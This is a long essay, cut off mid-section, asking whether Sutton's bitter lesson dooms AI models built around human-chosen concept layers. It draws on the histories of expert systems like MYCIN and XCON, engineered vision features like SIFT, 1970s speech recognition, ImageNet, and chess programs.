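# The bitter lesson and human-specified concept layers in AI models

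## The bitter lesson and the argument drawn from it

The bitter lesson is the claim that, throughout the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit growing computation have overtaken methods that build in human knowledge. The name comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that Richard Sutton posted on his website on 13 March 2019. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward, and he won the 2024 Turing Award for that work. Engineers now use the phrase as a test of almost any design, and some have used it to argue against a family of models that Sutton's essay does not discuss. These models have to work through concepts that people chose, so that a person can follow how they reach an answer. If the bitter lesson applies to them, this requirement will hold a capable model back, or its builders will eventually abandon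 it. Whether it applies depends on what Sutton argued and on several steps that other people have added to his argument.

### What Sutton argued

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. If the amount of computation the same money buys doubles every eighteen months, the rate he used in a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years but only fourfold during a three-year research project. Sutton thinks most researchers have worked as if their available computation would stay fixed, in which case adding more human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, he argues, programs that can use the extra computation outperform those that can't.

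Two classes of method, search and learning, seem able to use more computation without limit. Search means trying many courses of action and comparing their results, as a chess program does when it plays through millions of continuations before choosing a move. Learning means adjusting a system's internal numbers in response to data or experience until its results improve. When computers get faster, a search can go deeper and a learner can train for longer or at a larger size, without anyone having to supply more knowledge of the task.

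The evidence comes from four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers used to describe images using edges, simple solids and hand-designed local features. With deep neural networks, they dropped all of these and kept only convolution (the same small filter applied at every position in the image) and a few assumptions about which changes to an image do not matter.

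Chess is a less clear-cut example than this makes it sound. Nielsen, a physicist who has published notes on the essay, points out that many of the features Deep Blue, the 1997 program, used to judge positions came from deep chess knowledge, some of it from experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost. He calls the program a hybrid. The later AlphaZero, which taught itself chess with no hand-engineered features, fits the lesson better. Convolution, which Sutton's vision example retains, is also a human assumption about images.

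Sutton's essay never mentions expert systems, though readers often think of them as the standard case of the bitter lesson. These programs, prominent in the 1970s and 1980s, applied if-then rules taken from specialists in medicine, geology or chemistry. *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* (2025), a post on John D. Cook's blog, lists the essay's four fields and then extends the lesson to rule-based systems in general, all else being equal. Sutton would probably not object, since in the Sequoia interview he traced the essay at least as much to the symbolic AI he had lived through as to anything recent.

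Sutton condenses the history into four observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher. In the long run it plateaus and even inhibits further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. Since he expects built-in knowledge to help at first, a knowledge-based system that does well today is not a counterexample. A real test would compare the system with its rivals as computation grows.

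The essay's second general point is quoted less often but bears most directly on human concepts. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. They should instead build in only the methods that let a system find such things for itself. This adds to the historical argument a reason why hand-built knowledge should fail, because there is too much to write down and the part people can write down is a poor sample. Sutton made the point more sharply in 2026, when he told Sequoia Capital that nobody can say what the right abstractions are, because they depend on the world the agent is in.

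### What a concept layer is

Suppose a model has to name the species of a bird in a photograph. An ordinary neural network goes from pixels to species through millions of internal numbers that have no clear meaning to a person. A model with a concept layer first estimates whether the bird has a hooked beak and whether it has a red breast, then uses those estimates to choose a species. It would favour a crimson rosella, an Australian parrot, if both estimates were high, and a robin if only the estimate for a red breast were high. In general, a concept layer is a set of internal variables, each tied to a concept people can name, through which some or all of a model's prediction passes.

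The strictest version sends everything through the named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its usual name and a simple way to build it from an ordinary network. One layer is resized to have one unit per concept, and training adds a penalty whenever a unit disagrees with the labels people have supplied for its concept. The prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* turns the image *x* into concept values and *f* computes the answer from those values alone. The paper's bird model used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to tell 200 species apart. Looser designs add a residual channel, a path that carries information past the named concepts to the output.

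People gain legibility, the degree to which a person can tell what a system's internal variables mean and how they produce its output. If the model detects a hooked beak on a robin, a user can see the mistake, set the value for that feature to zero and watch the predicted species change. The gain is partial because the network that finds beaks among the pixels stays as opaque as before. For this reason, *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred works on such models, describes their interpretability as selective.

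People who discuss "concepts" in neural networks often mean different things by the word, and the birds help to keep them apart.

- **Concepts chosen by people and built in.** Someone decides before training that the model will have a variable for "hooked beak", and training forces that variable to match human labels. This is hand-specified concept structure: categories, rules or features that people choose and build into a system.
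- **Concepts learned freely.** Someone trains the same network on species names alone. It forms a learned representation, meaning internal variables whose meanings nobody assigned. One variable might respond to curved beaks, another to a mixture of beak and background foliage for which English has no word.
- **Learned features named afterwards.** A researcher examines the finished network, finds a variable that responds to hooked beaks and writes that label on it. The label changes nothing in the model, which performs exactly as it did before.

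Much current interpretability research consists of naming a model's features after training. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that splits a trained model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, which researchers then try to name. The bitter lesson gives no obvious reason to expect such work to slow a model down, because the work doesn't constrain training.

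Some intermediate designs keep the bottleneck but drop the list of concepts that people write in advance. Knab and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models that discover recurring patterns in data, name them, and then use them to make predictions. The blog post *scalable end-to-end interpretability* describes an AI assistant that studies another model by compressing its activity into a short list of learned concepts, and recommends the approach partly because it feels "most aligned with the bitter lesson".

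A model whose internal variables are "learned freely" can still depend on human knowledge. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 essay, points out that a chess program can generate its own data by playing, whereas people had to write every sentence a language model trains on. Sutton regards large language models as both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They scaled enormously with computation, but they depend on a finite stock of human text. For concept layers, then, the contrast that matters is only between internal variables that people specify and those a model learns, even if it learns them from human text.

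### The argument in steps

People usually make the case against concept layers in a passing remark. In *where the bitter lesson ends* (2024), George Hotz, the founder of the driver-assistance company comma, cites Sutton to support the rule that driving software should contain no reference to traffic cones. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) reports a broader version that he hears from sceptics, who say that proposals informed by interpretability are customised systems and that customised systems lose to scale. The assumption that human-meaningful structure must weaken a model is common enough that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) opens by disputing it. The full argument has three premises.

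1. In past cases, learned representations overtook hand-specified structure.
2. The hand-specification caused the defeat.
3. A concept layer made of human-chosen concepts is structure of the same kind.

**Conclusion:** such a layer will hold a capable model back, or information will bypass it, or its builders will drop it.

Premise 1 is well documented, although it does not cover all of Sutton's evidence. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, as he notes, so its victory is evidence for search, not for learned representations. The premise is also supported by a precedent much closer to concept layers than anything in the essay. Koh and colleagues report that models which recognised faces and animals through named attributes already existed in 2009, and that end-to-end networks, trained to go straight from raw input to answer, soon overtook them in accuracy.

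It is harder to show that the specification caused the failures. An approach can lose because its central idea limits it, or because it had less data, less money or fewer people. Sutton's explanation mixes the two. He says that time spent on human knowledge is time not spent on scalable methods, that researchers become psychologically committed to one side, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method until it can no longer make good use of general techniques. Only the last reason is about the systems rather than the people who build them. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked him why one could not start from human knowledge and scale up from there. Sutton replied that one always could, and that there was no reason why it had to be bad, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He added that he was speculating about why. This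 leaves premise 2 without much support from Sutton, whom people usually cite for it. If researchers lost because they grew attached to their rules, a team that adds a concept layer to a large trained network and keeps scaling the network need not repeat the mistake.

Premise 3 depends on what "the same kind" means. Koh and colleagues grant that building a concept bottleneck resembles traditional feature engineering, since both require someone to specify the intermediate features. But they note that in feature engineering people also write the functions that compute low-level features from the raw input, whereas a concept bottleneck model learns from examples how to get from pixels to "hooked beak". Concept bottleneck models largely escape the lesson if the old systems failed because handwritten detectors were brittle, but they share the fault if those systems failed because their designers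 decided in advance which things in the world were worth detecting. Sutton's remarks on the contents of minds suggest the second explanation.

A concept list is also a prior, an assumption about the task built into a model before it sees data. The bird model is built on the assumption that 112 attributes are enough to tell 200 species apart. Knab and colleagues explain that when such an assumption is false, information relevant to the task either gets lost at the bottleneck or leaks through it in ways that make the concepts less readable. These outcomes correspond to two of the failures in the conclusion, a model held back and a layer bypassed. How much is lost, and whether the loss grows as models get larger, depends on the design.

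Interpretability researchers take the argument seriously enough to explain why it doesn't apply to their work. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay, Goodfire, a company that uses interpretability tools to steer training, says that it has no interest in "hard-wiring specific preconceptions" and that this puts it on the right side of the lesson. Potts likewise denies that proposals informed by interpretability have to be customised. His example is how transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep track of word order. Researchers studied how the early scheme failed and found others that scaled better, without building in any human concept. Both replies defend interpretability research in general, but they don't defend a layer of human-chosen concepts, which is hard-wired by design.

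### Two readings of the lesson

"The bitter lesson" can be read weakly, as saying that approaches built on human knowledge have lost in the past, or strongly, as saying that they must lose given enough time and computation. Sutton's 2019 text gives some support to each reading. He calls his four points historical observations, but he also writes, without giving a date, that giving machines our own picture of how we reason "does not work in the long run".

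His later statements favour the weak reading. He told Patel that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next seventy years. He told Sequoia Capital that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that it is opposed to learning only in practice. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise says that approaches that scale with computation "tend to" outperform those based on domain knowledge. The *human knowledge loophole* essay calls this the "soft" interpretation and contrasts it with a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. The case against concept layers does not depend on the hard interpretation, since a human-chosen vocabulary could be a handicap even if progress also takes clever algorithms.

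The conclusion that a concept layer *will* fail requires the strong reading. The weak reading supports only a bet that it will. That bet would be reasonable, given how often the pattern has recurred, but nobody can estimate the probability of failure from Sutton's history. He chose his four fields as prominent examples of researchers learning the lesson late, and did not set out to count the cases in which built-in structure survived.

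The best argument for the strong reading is the argument from complexity. If nobody can know the right abstractions in advance, any fixed list will be wrong somewhere, and a more capable model will run into its gaps more often. The main argument against it comes from settings where something other than computation is scarce. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that human-imposed structure works better when data are finite and the world keeps changing. Its example is a physician who refuses to let a model use a patient's time of admission as a predictor. She is enforcing a judgement about causes that, according to the paper, no amount of data would teach. The paper also claims that Sutton assumes infinite, unchanging data, an assumption he never states. But he does focus on computation and says little about what happens when useful data run short, and a rule about what *must* happen would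 have to cover that case too.

Another reply is that Sutton's history is accurate but legibility constraints have a different purpose. The researchers he describes built in knowledge to make their systems perform better. A legibility constraint requires some internal variables to be readable so that people can inspect or correct the model, and those people may accept some loss of performance in return.

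## Expert systems: knowledge written as readable rules

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan designed MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating serious infections, at Stanford University in the 1970s. Other medical programs at the time computed the probabilities of diseases without following a doctor's reasoning, but they wanted MYCIN's knowledge to be readable and chose if-then rules. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, recounts that they thought users would accept the program only if it gave reasonable explanations as well as good advice. *Explanation as a Topic* reports that a later survey of 200 physicians found good explanations to be the most important requirement for such a program. Expert systems therefore bear on both whether human-written knowledge holds a system back and how much understanding people get in return.

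### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the program that uses it. The knowledge base holds what specialists know, mostly as if-then rules. The inference engine, a general program that contains no medical or chemical knowledge, chooses which rules to try and draws conclusions from them. An explanation facility records these steps so that a user can ask about them.

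MYCIN's engine worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that could establish the organism's identity and treated each rule's conditions as new goals, which might require further rules. When no rule could supply a fact it needed, it prompted the physician for it. MYCIN had no direct access to patients or microscope slides, so a person had to examine them and enter the findings in the program's vocabulary.

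Rule 037 has four conditions: the organism is gram-negative (one of the two groups into which a standard staining test sorts bacteria), it is rod-shaped, it can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital. If all four hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions are definitely true. Specialists chose these factors using their judgement. If the conditions had a certainty of only 0.5, the rule would contribute 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so 0.8 and 0.5 gave 0.9.

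Scott, Clancey and colleagues' *Methods for Generating Explanations* reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts a physician to enter whether the infection was acquired in hospital. Instead of answering, the physician types WHY. The program displays a message that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists the three conditions of rule 037 already established, and shows what it will conclude if the fourth also holds. When the physician types WHY again, it shows that the category is needed because rule 003 uses it to identify the organism. The physician then types HOW to find out where earlier findings came from. For the finding about growth with or without oxygen, MYCIN displays rule 027 and its certainty factor. For the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

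Producing these answers took little intelligence. MYCIN's builders composed every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate a rule into English without anyone writing a description of it. The program also recorded each goal in a consultation, the rules it tried for that goal and why any of them failed, so the rule it showed the user was the one it had used.

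### What the systems achieved

MYCIN gave good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979) describes a test on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a physician who did not know the program's methods. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less senior doctors and students, and the doctors who had treated the patients each supplied a prescription for every case. Eight outside specialists then rated all hundred prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the medical student.

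MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, a small lead based on only ten cases. But MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable infection, while half of the ten prescribers failed at least once. The doctors who treated the patients also covered every treatable infection, though often by giving several broad-spectrum drugs where one or none would have been enough. On this task, relying on handwritten knowledge did not make the program worse than the people who supplied that knowledge.

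But MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. Yu and colleagues had left open whether practising physicians would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible for its advice. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives a more general reason for the weak demand: diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so solving it didn't help doctors much.

The best-known commercial success was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for Digital Equipment Corporation. The company sold minicomputers in many combinations of parts and had failed to write an ordinary program that could turn an order into a workable configuration. R1 did this with rules. The rules determined what to do at each step, so the program needed little search, unlike the 1997 chess program in Sutton's essay. XCON went on to configure nearly all of the company's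 VAX computers, and the savings usually quoted range from $25 million to $40 million a year.

XCON grew large because it was successful, and the products it configured kept changing. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which comes to roughly sixty a week. They call its performance satisfactory but say it was becoming increasingly difficult to change. Digital responded by writing a successor in a new rule language designed for easier maintenance.

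Cyc was a far larger attempt to write knowledge down. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense, written as facts and rules in formal logic that many programs could share. After four decades, its staff had entered tens of millions of assertions, and by common estimates the project had taken about $200 million and two thousand person-years of work. Lenat expected Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to acquire most of the rest by reading. That never happened, although some companies and government agencies used the system. Its owner kept most of the knowledge base private, so outside researchers have had little chance to measure how well Cyc reasons.

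### Why they stalled

The most often cited cause is the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Getting specialists' knowledge into rules was slow and expensive, partly because specialists don't hold their knowledge in that form. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or they gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that he concluded they were not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Senator notes that companies selling expert system "shells", engines without any knowledge in them, failed because adding the knowledge was the major cost. By 1987 the main American AI conference was grouping papers on knowledge acquisition with papers on machine learning.

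Most of this difficulty came from writing the inference by hand rather than choosing the concepts. A physician can easily identify alcoholism and meningitis as relevant, but will find it much harder to say how strongly one bears on the other and in which circumstances.

Brittleness has more to do with concepts. A brittle system does well on familiar cases but fails badly just outside them, often without warning. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, point out that explicit rules often omit the limits of the knowledge they encode, and use MYCIN as an example. Clancey describes an outbreak that MYCIN would have failed to diagnose. Meningitis caused by the fungus coccidioides appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not travelled to the San Joaquin Valley, where the fungus normally lives, because freak winds had carried it to them. A human expert could work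 this out from an understanding of how infection spreads, but MYCIN had no such understanding and no variable for the wind. A concept layer could have the same gap, and so could a freely trained network if every earlier patient in its data had been to the valley.

Sutton gave his own explanation of brittleness more than seventeen years before *The Bitter Lesson*, in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), which did name expert systems and Cyc. He argued that a system can build up and maintain knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge without human help. A chess program that searches checks its choices by working out where each move leads. Many early chess programs instead relied on rules about which kinds of move to make in which kinds of position. As programmers added rules, the rules interacted in unforeseen ways, and the programs needed constant repair. Sutton expected the same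 of any system whose errors only people could find. It would stay limited to what people could monitor and understand, a limit he summed up as "Never program anything bigger than your head".

XCON's maintenance burden fits this account, though the program still worked with 6,200 rules, surely more than one person could keep in mind. The limit seems to have been how easily people could change a large rule base, rather than how large it could get. The 2001 essay also gives a reason within the systems themselves why hand-built knowledge should fail, which the 2019 essay mostly does not. The reason is that only a person could test the knowledge. But this would apply equally to hand-written rules about variables that no human had named, and much less to human-chosen variables whose connections a program learns and tests against data.

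Any configuration program would have needed some of this upkeep, because Digital kept bringing out new products. Poor software design added to the work. Clancey writes that a rule base, like any other program, needs documentation and a clear structure if people are to extend it. Digital's decision to change its rule language suggests that its engineers saw the problem similarly.

Expert systems also declined for reasons unrelated to their use of human concepts. Many ran on specialised computers that cheaper general-purpose workstations soon overtook. According to Senator, inflated promises left sponsors disappointed, and stand-alone expert systems fitted badly with the databases that were often the core technology in large organisations. Even at Digital, most of the work on XCON did not deal directly with AI problems. Rule processing survived as a feature of ordinary database software.

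The timing also makes expert systems a weaker precedent than they seem. The boom ended in the late 1980s, when statistical learning was only beginning to leave research laboratories and more than twenty years before deep networks transformed computer vision. Learned systems have since far surpassed rule bases. But expert systems lost their funding and reputation before a learned system was ready to replace them, so their decline does not by itself show that learned representations outperformed hand-specified ones.

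### How readable the rules were

Clancey, who had joined the MYCIN project in 1975, built GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He expected to reuse MYCIN's explanation facility, but was surprised by how little it could do for a student. His work tested a point that critics of expert systems usually grant, that people could at least read them.

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words in the rule meant but couldn't understand why it was correct. The drug binds to growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. Someone who knows this also knows when to break the rule, for instance when the infection might kill the child. MYCIN could print the rule but couldn't explain it, because nobody had encoded the reason.

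The order of a rule's conditions contained a second kind of hidden knowledge. A rule about alcoholic patients first checks that the infection is meningitis and that it is bacterial, then that the patient is over 17, and only then whether the patient is an alcoholic. The order makes no logical difference, but it made the program settle the general diagnosis before the details, and the age condition kept it from asking about alcoholism in young children. The program had no way to explain this strategy. The order of competing rules, however, was arbitrary. MYCIN tried them in numerical order, so it sometimes asked one question before another only because of how the rules were numbered.

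MYCIN also lacked many of the concepts a doctor would use. One rule went straight from a low white blood cell count to a list of likely bacteria, headed by *E. coli* at 0.75. A doctor would explain that a low count is a sign of weakened immunity, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. The rule omitted these steps because the program could reach the right answer without them. For similar reasons, the knowledge base didn't state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A system made entirely of human-written rules could therefore have fewer human concepts between its input and its answer than a concept layer would impose.

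The meanings of MYCIN's terms could drift. "Significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a culture, because rule authors used whichever existing term gave the right result. Clancey called this concept broadening and observed that it did not harm the program's performance but made the program harder for people to understand and change. It resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck model, where a concept's value carries information beyond its stated meaning, but in MYCIN the rule authors caused it. Clancey first hoped that better-designed representations would prevent broadening, but by 1993 he thought it was an inherent part of how representations change.

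Wallis and Shortliffe write that the rules often left out causal mechanisms that experts knew because they were designed largely for efficiency. Their example is a rule for combining two antibiotics that does not mention that the drugs reinforce each other. Bobrow and colleagues judged that on the computers of 1986, systems that reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for large real-world problems. Clancey and others did rebuild MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, with the strategy and the categories of disease written out separately, but they needed many hours with MYCIN's original authors to work out what the rules were for. Clancey later noted that writing out exactly when a strategy applies also has drawbacks, because the program must then check more facts and may fail to use the strategy where it would have helped.

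Clancey held the rules to a teacher's demanding standard. A specialist who already knew why tetracycline harms children could follow MYCIN's reasoning and spot a wrong step. In that sense the rules were legible, far more so than a neural network. They were much less useful to someone who needed to know whether a rule was right, or when to set it aside. Clancey came to think that whether a representation is a "glass box" always depends partly on what the people using it already know and do.

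### What people wrote and what training supplies

People chose MYCIN's terms, wrote every rule that connected them and set the certainty factors, and the physician using it entered the observations. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, people supplied only the attributes and labelled examples of them, and training produced the mappings into and out of those attributes. A comparable model for meningitis would have a variable for "weakened immunity" that its designers required, but would learn from patient records how to detect it and how much weight to give it.

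That difference removes much of the work that made expert systems expensive. Engineers no longer have to ask specialists for thousands of rules, although someone still has to supply labels for the concepts. They can retrain both mappings on new examples when conditions change, and they can measure errors on held-out cases instead of reading through a rule base. This partly provides the automatic checking that Sutton demanded in 2001, though it leaves the list of concepts largely unchecked. Training can reduce a useless concept's influence to almost nothing, but it cannot add a named variable for something nobody listed, such as a wind-borne fungus.

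A concept layer is also less readable than MYCIN. A physician could trace a MYCIN prescription back through every rule to an answer that someone had typed, but a user of the bird model can trace a prediction back only as far as concepts such as "hooked beak", which a neural network detects in the image.

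## Engineered features in speech, vision and board games

An engineered feature is a quantity that a program computes from raw input using a formula that people wrote. For decades, most systems that recognised speech or images used such formulas to turn the sound or picture into a list of features, and then used a learning algorithm to map the features to an answer. These systems left more to training than MYCIN did, but Sutton still counts their features as human knowledge, and much of his evidence is that other systems outperformed them. People can't always interpret the values of a feature they wrote, and a feature resembles a concept layer only if they can.

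### How SIFT describes an image

SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) is the engineered vision feature that Sutton mentions by name. David Lowe of the University of British Columbia designed it to find the same point on an object in different photographs, even if the camera has moved or the light has changed. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes the method.

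1. The program blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts neighbouring copies from each other, which gives a stack of difference images. It picks out any point whose value is higher or lower than those of all 26 neighbours: eight in the same image and nine each in the images above and below. It then discards faint points and points along edges. About 2,000 remain in a typical image of 500 by 500 pixels.
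2. Around each point it measures the gradient, meaning the direction in which brightness changes fastest and how steep the change is. It measures everything else relative to the dominant direction, so turning the photograph makes no difference.
3. It samples the gradient on a 16 by 16 grid around the point and divides the grid into 16 squares.
4. In each square it adds up the strength of the gradients in each of eight directions. Sixteen squares with eight totals each give 128 numbers.
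5. It scales the 128 numbers to a standard overall size, which cancels changes in contrast. It then cuts any number above 0.2 down to 0.2 and scales them again, so that a few strong gradients caused by uneven lighting cannot dominate.

Lowe built knowledge of how photographs of the same thing differ into this design, but the calculation does not refer to parts of objects, such as eyes or wheels. For example, it adds up gradients within a square, so an edge can shift by up to four samples and still count towards the same total. Lowe took this idea from a model of cells in the visual cortex. He settled other details by experiment, and found that using more squares or directions could make matching worse.

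Anyone who knows the formula can state what each of the 128 numbers measures, such as how strongly brightness changes towards the upper right in one small square, but it is much harder to tell what the square shows. Researchers tested this with HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), a close relative of SIFT that covers a whole region of an image rather than selected points. HOG is usually displayed as a black-and-white diagram of short lines. *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012) asked people to name objects from these diagrams and from pictures that algorithms had reconstructed from the same HOG numbers. People generally did poorly with the diagrams and took longest over them. A later version of the study, *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), gave the diagrams to MIT doctoral students in computer vision, who did slightly better than untrained people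 given the same diagrams but no better than untrained people given the reconstructions.

### What the 1970s speech programme tested

Harpy, the most accurate system in DARPA's speech competition, relied on a great deal of human knowledge, although Sutton credits hidden Markov models, a statistical method, with winning. The programme ran from 1971 to 1976 and required systems to understand connected sentences using a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with an error rate below 10%. Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre built at Carnegie Mellon University, met these targets. People had written its grammar, its pronunciation dictionary and its rules for how sounds change where one word runs into the next. A program compiled all of this into a single network of about 15,000 states, in which every complete path was an acceptable sentence. Harpy then searched for the path that best fitted the recording, following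 many paths at once and dropping those that fitted much worse than the best one.

Hearsay-II, from the same university, drew on similar knowledge but kept it in separate modules for syllables, words and phrases. Each module added its guesses to a shared memory, called a blackboard, where the other modules could use them. Harpy's better results support Sutton's view of search, since one uniform search over a large network beat a more elaborate design. But people had written most of the knowledge in both systems, so the results don't show that learned knowledge beats human knowledge.

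A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a process that moves between hidden states. Each state has probabilities of producing particular sounds and of moving to other states, and training estimates these probabilities from recordings. James Baker's Dragon system at Carnegie Mellon used such a model by 1975, and Harpy borrowed Dragon's idea of a single network. But researchers at IBM, outside the DARPA programme, did much of the work that made the method practical, and it became standard in the 1980s. Sutton is right about which approach eventually won, but he merges two events roughly a decade apart.

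The statistical systems also kept some human concepts. Most built words out of phonemes, the units of sound that linguists had defined, and looked up each word's phonemes in a dictionary that people had written. Training determined the probabilities, but these human-defined units between sound and words are closer to a concept layer than anything in SIFT. Systems of this kind led the field for about thirty years. Networks that learned to go straight from sound to letters began to make phonemes unnecessary only in the 2010s.

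### Learned features take over in vision

In computer vision the change was faster and easier to measure. The ImageNet challenge, an annual competition that began in 2010, gave every team the same 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Its main score was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct category was not among a system's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, lists a winning error of 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet, a large convolutional network, won. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of about 26%, so two years of work on engineered features had lowered the error by roughly two percentage points.

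According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the runner-up used Fisher vectors, which summarise an image's local descriptors, and trained simple classifiers on them. AlexNet took each pixel's red, green and blue values as input and learned everything after that, using 60 million parameters. By 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25%.

Object detection, which requires a system to find each object in a picture as well as name it, followed a year later. The leading approach, the deformable part model, describes an object with one template for the whole and several for its parts. The parts can move relative to each other, but this lowers the score. These models compared their templates with HOG features, and their results on PASCAL VOC, the standard test of 20 object types, had barely improved since 2010. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and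 semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, which proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, runs each through a convolutional network and classifies the resulting features. On the 2010 version of the test, R-CNN scored 53.7% in mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms, against 33.4% for deformable part models.

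A fairer comparison is with a third system, which used the same proposed regions as R-CNN but described them with SIFT and related features. It scored 35.1%, so most of R-CNN's lead came from its features. But R-CNN's network had first trained on ImageNet's labelled images, which the older detectors did not use, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learned features from that of more data. Earlier attempts to replace or supplement HOG with simpler learned features had gained little. On the 2007 test, deformable part models scored 33.7% with HOG alone and 34.3% with a small learned dictionary of image patches.

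Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of the handwritten features separately from the rest of the older design. In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, they kept the deformable parts but replaced HOG with features from a trained network. The new model beat the HOG versions by a wide margin. It also slightly outperformed a comparable version of R-CNN and ran about ten times faster. The assumption that objects consist of movable parts had therefore not been limiting the older detectors, at least at that level of performance.

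Some learned features would also be easier to name than any number in a HOG diagram. Girshick, Donahue and their co-workers looked at the image regions that most strongly activated individual units in R-CNN's network. They found units that responded to people or text, but also one that responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's 2019 essay within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learned vision systems still depend on human work, which has moved to other parts of the process. People designed convolution so that a network would not have to learn separately that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. They also choose the architecture, collect the training images and label them according to what they want the system to learn. Brooks would have built in more, such as colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's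 colour under different lighting. His example was a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He wrote that a solution should be judged by all the resources it uses, including human ingenuity and electricity.

Brooks is right about where the human work went, and his account makes the lesson narrower than Sutton's wording suggests. The network that displaced HOG learned from a list of human concepts, since ImageNet's categories are nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. But people gave the network those concepts as answers and let it find its own intermediate steps, whereas a concept layer also fixes some of those steps.

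### Stockfish and the end of handwritten chess knowledge

Sutton's chess example, Deep Blue's victory in 1997, is poor evidence about readable structure. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, but Nielsen notes that it evaluated them with roughly 8,000 features. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if a pawn of its own side blocked the file but might leave it by capturing an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen guesses that a system built like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. He also complains that Sutton writes "ultimately" without giving a date, though the end of handwritten evaluation in a leading chess program can now be dated.

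Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, searches through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Until 2020 its evaluation was a sum of terms that a chess player would recognise. *Chess*, a set of university course notes (Cafiero, 2026), gives the middle-game version, which adds up White's advantage over Black in material, mobility, pawn structure, threats, king safety and several other respects. Each term usually had one weight for the middle game and another for the endgame, and the program blended them as pieces left the board.

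Stockfish's source code contains the weights, and its *evaluate.cpp* file shows how the main terms worked. To score mobility, the program counted the useful squares each piece attacked. A knight that attacked none lost 62 points in the middle game and 79 in the endgame, in the program's internal units, while a knight that attacked eight gained 37 and 26. The pawn structure code penalized isolated, doubled and backward pawns separately. An isolated pawn, which has no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file, lost at least 1 point in the middle game and 20 in the endgame.

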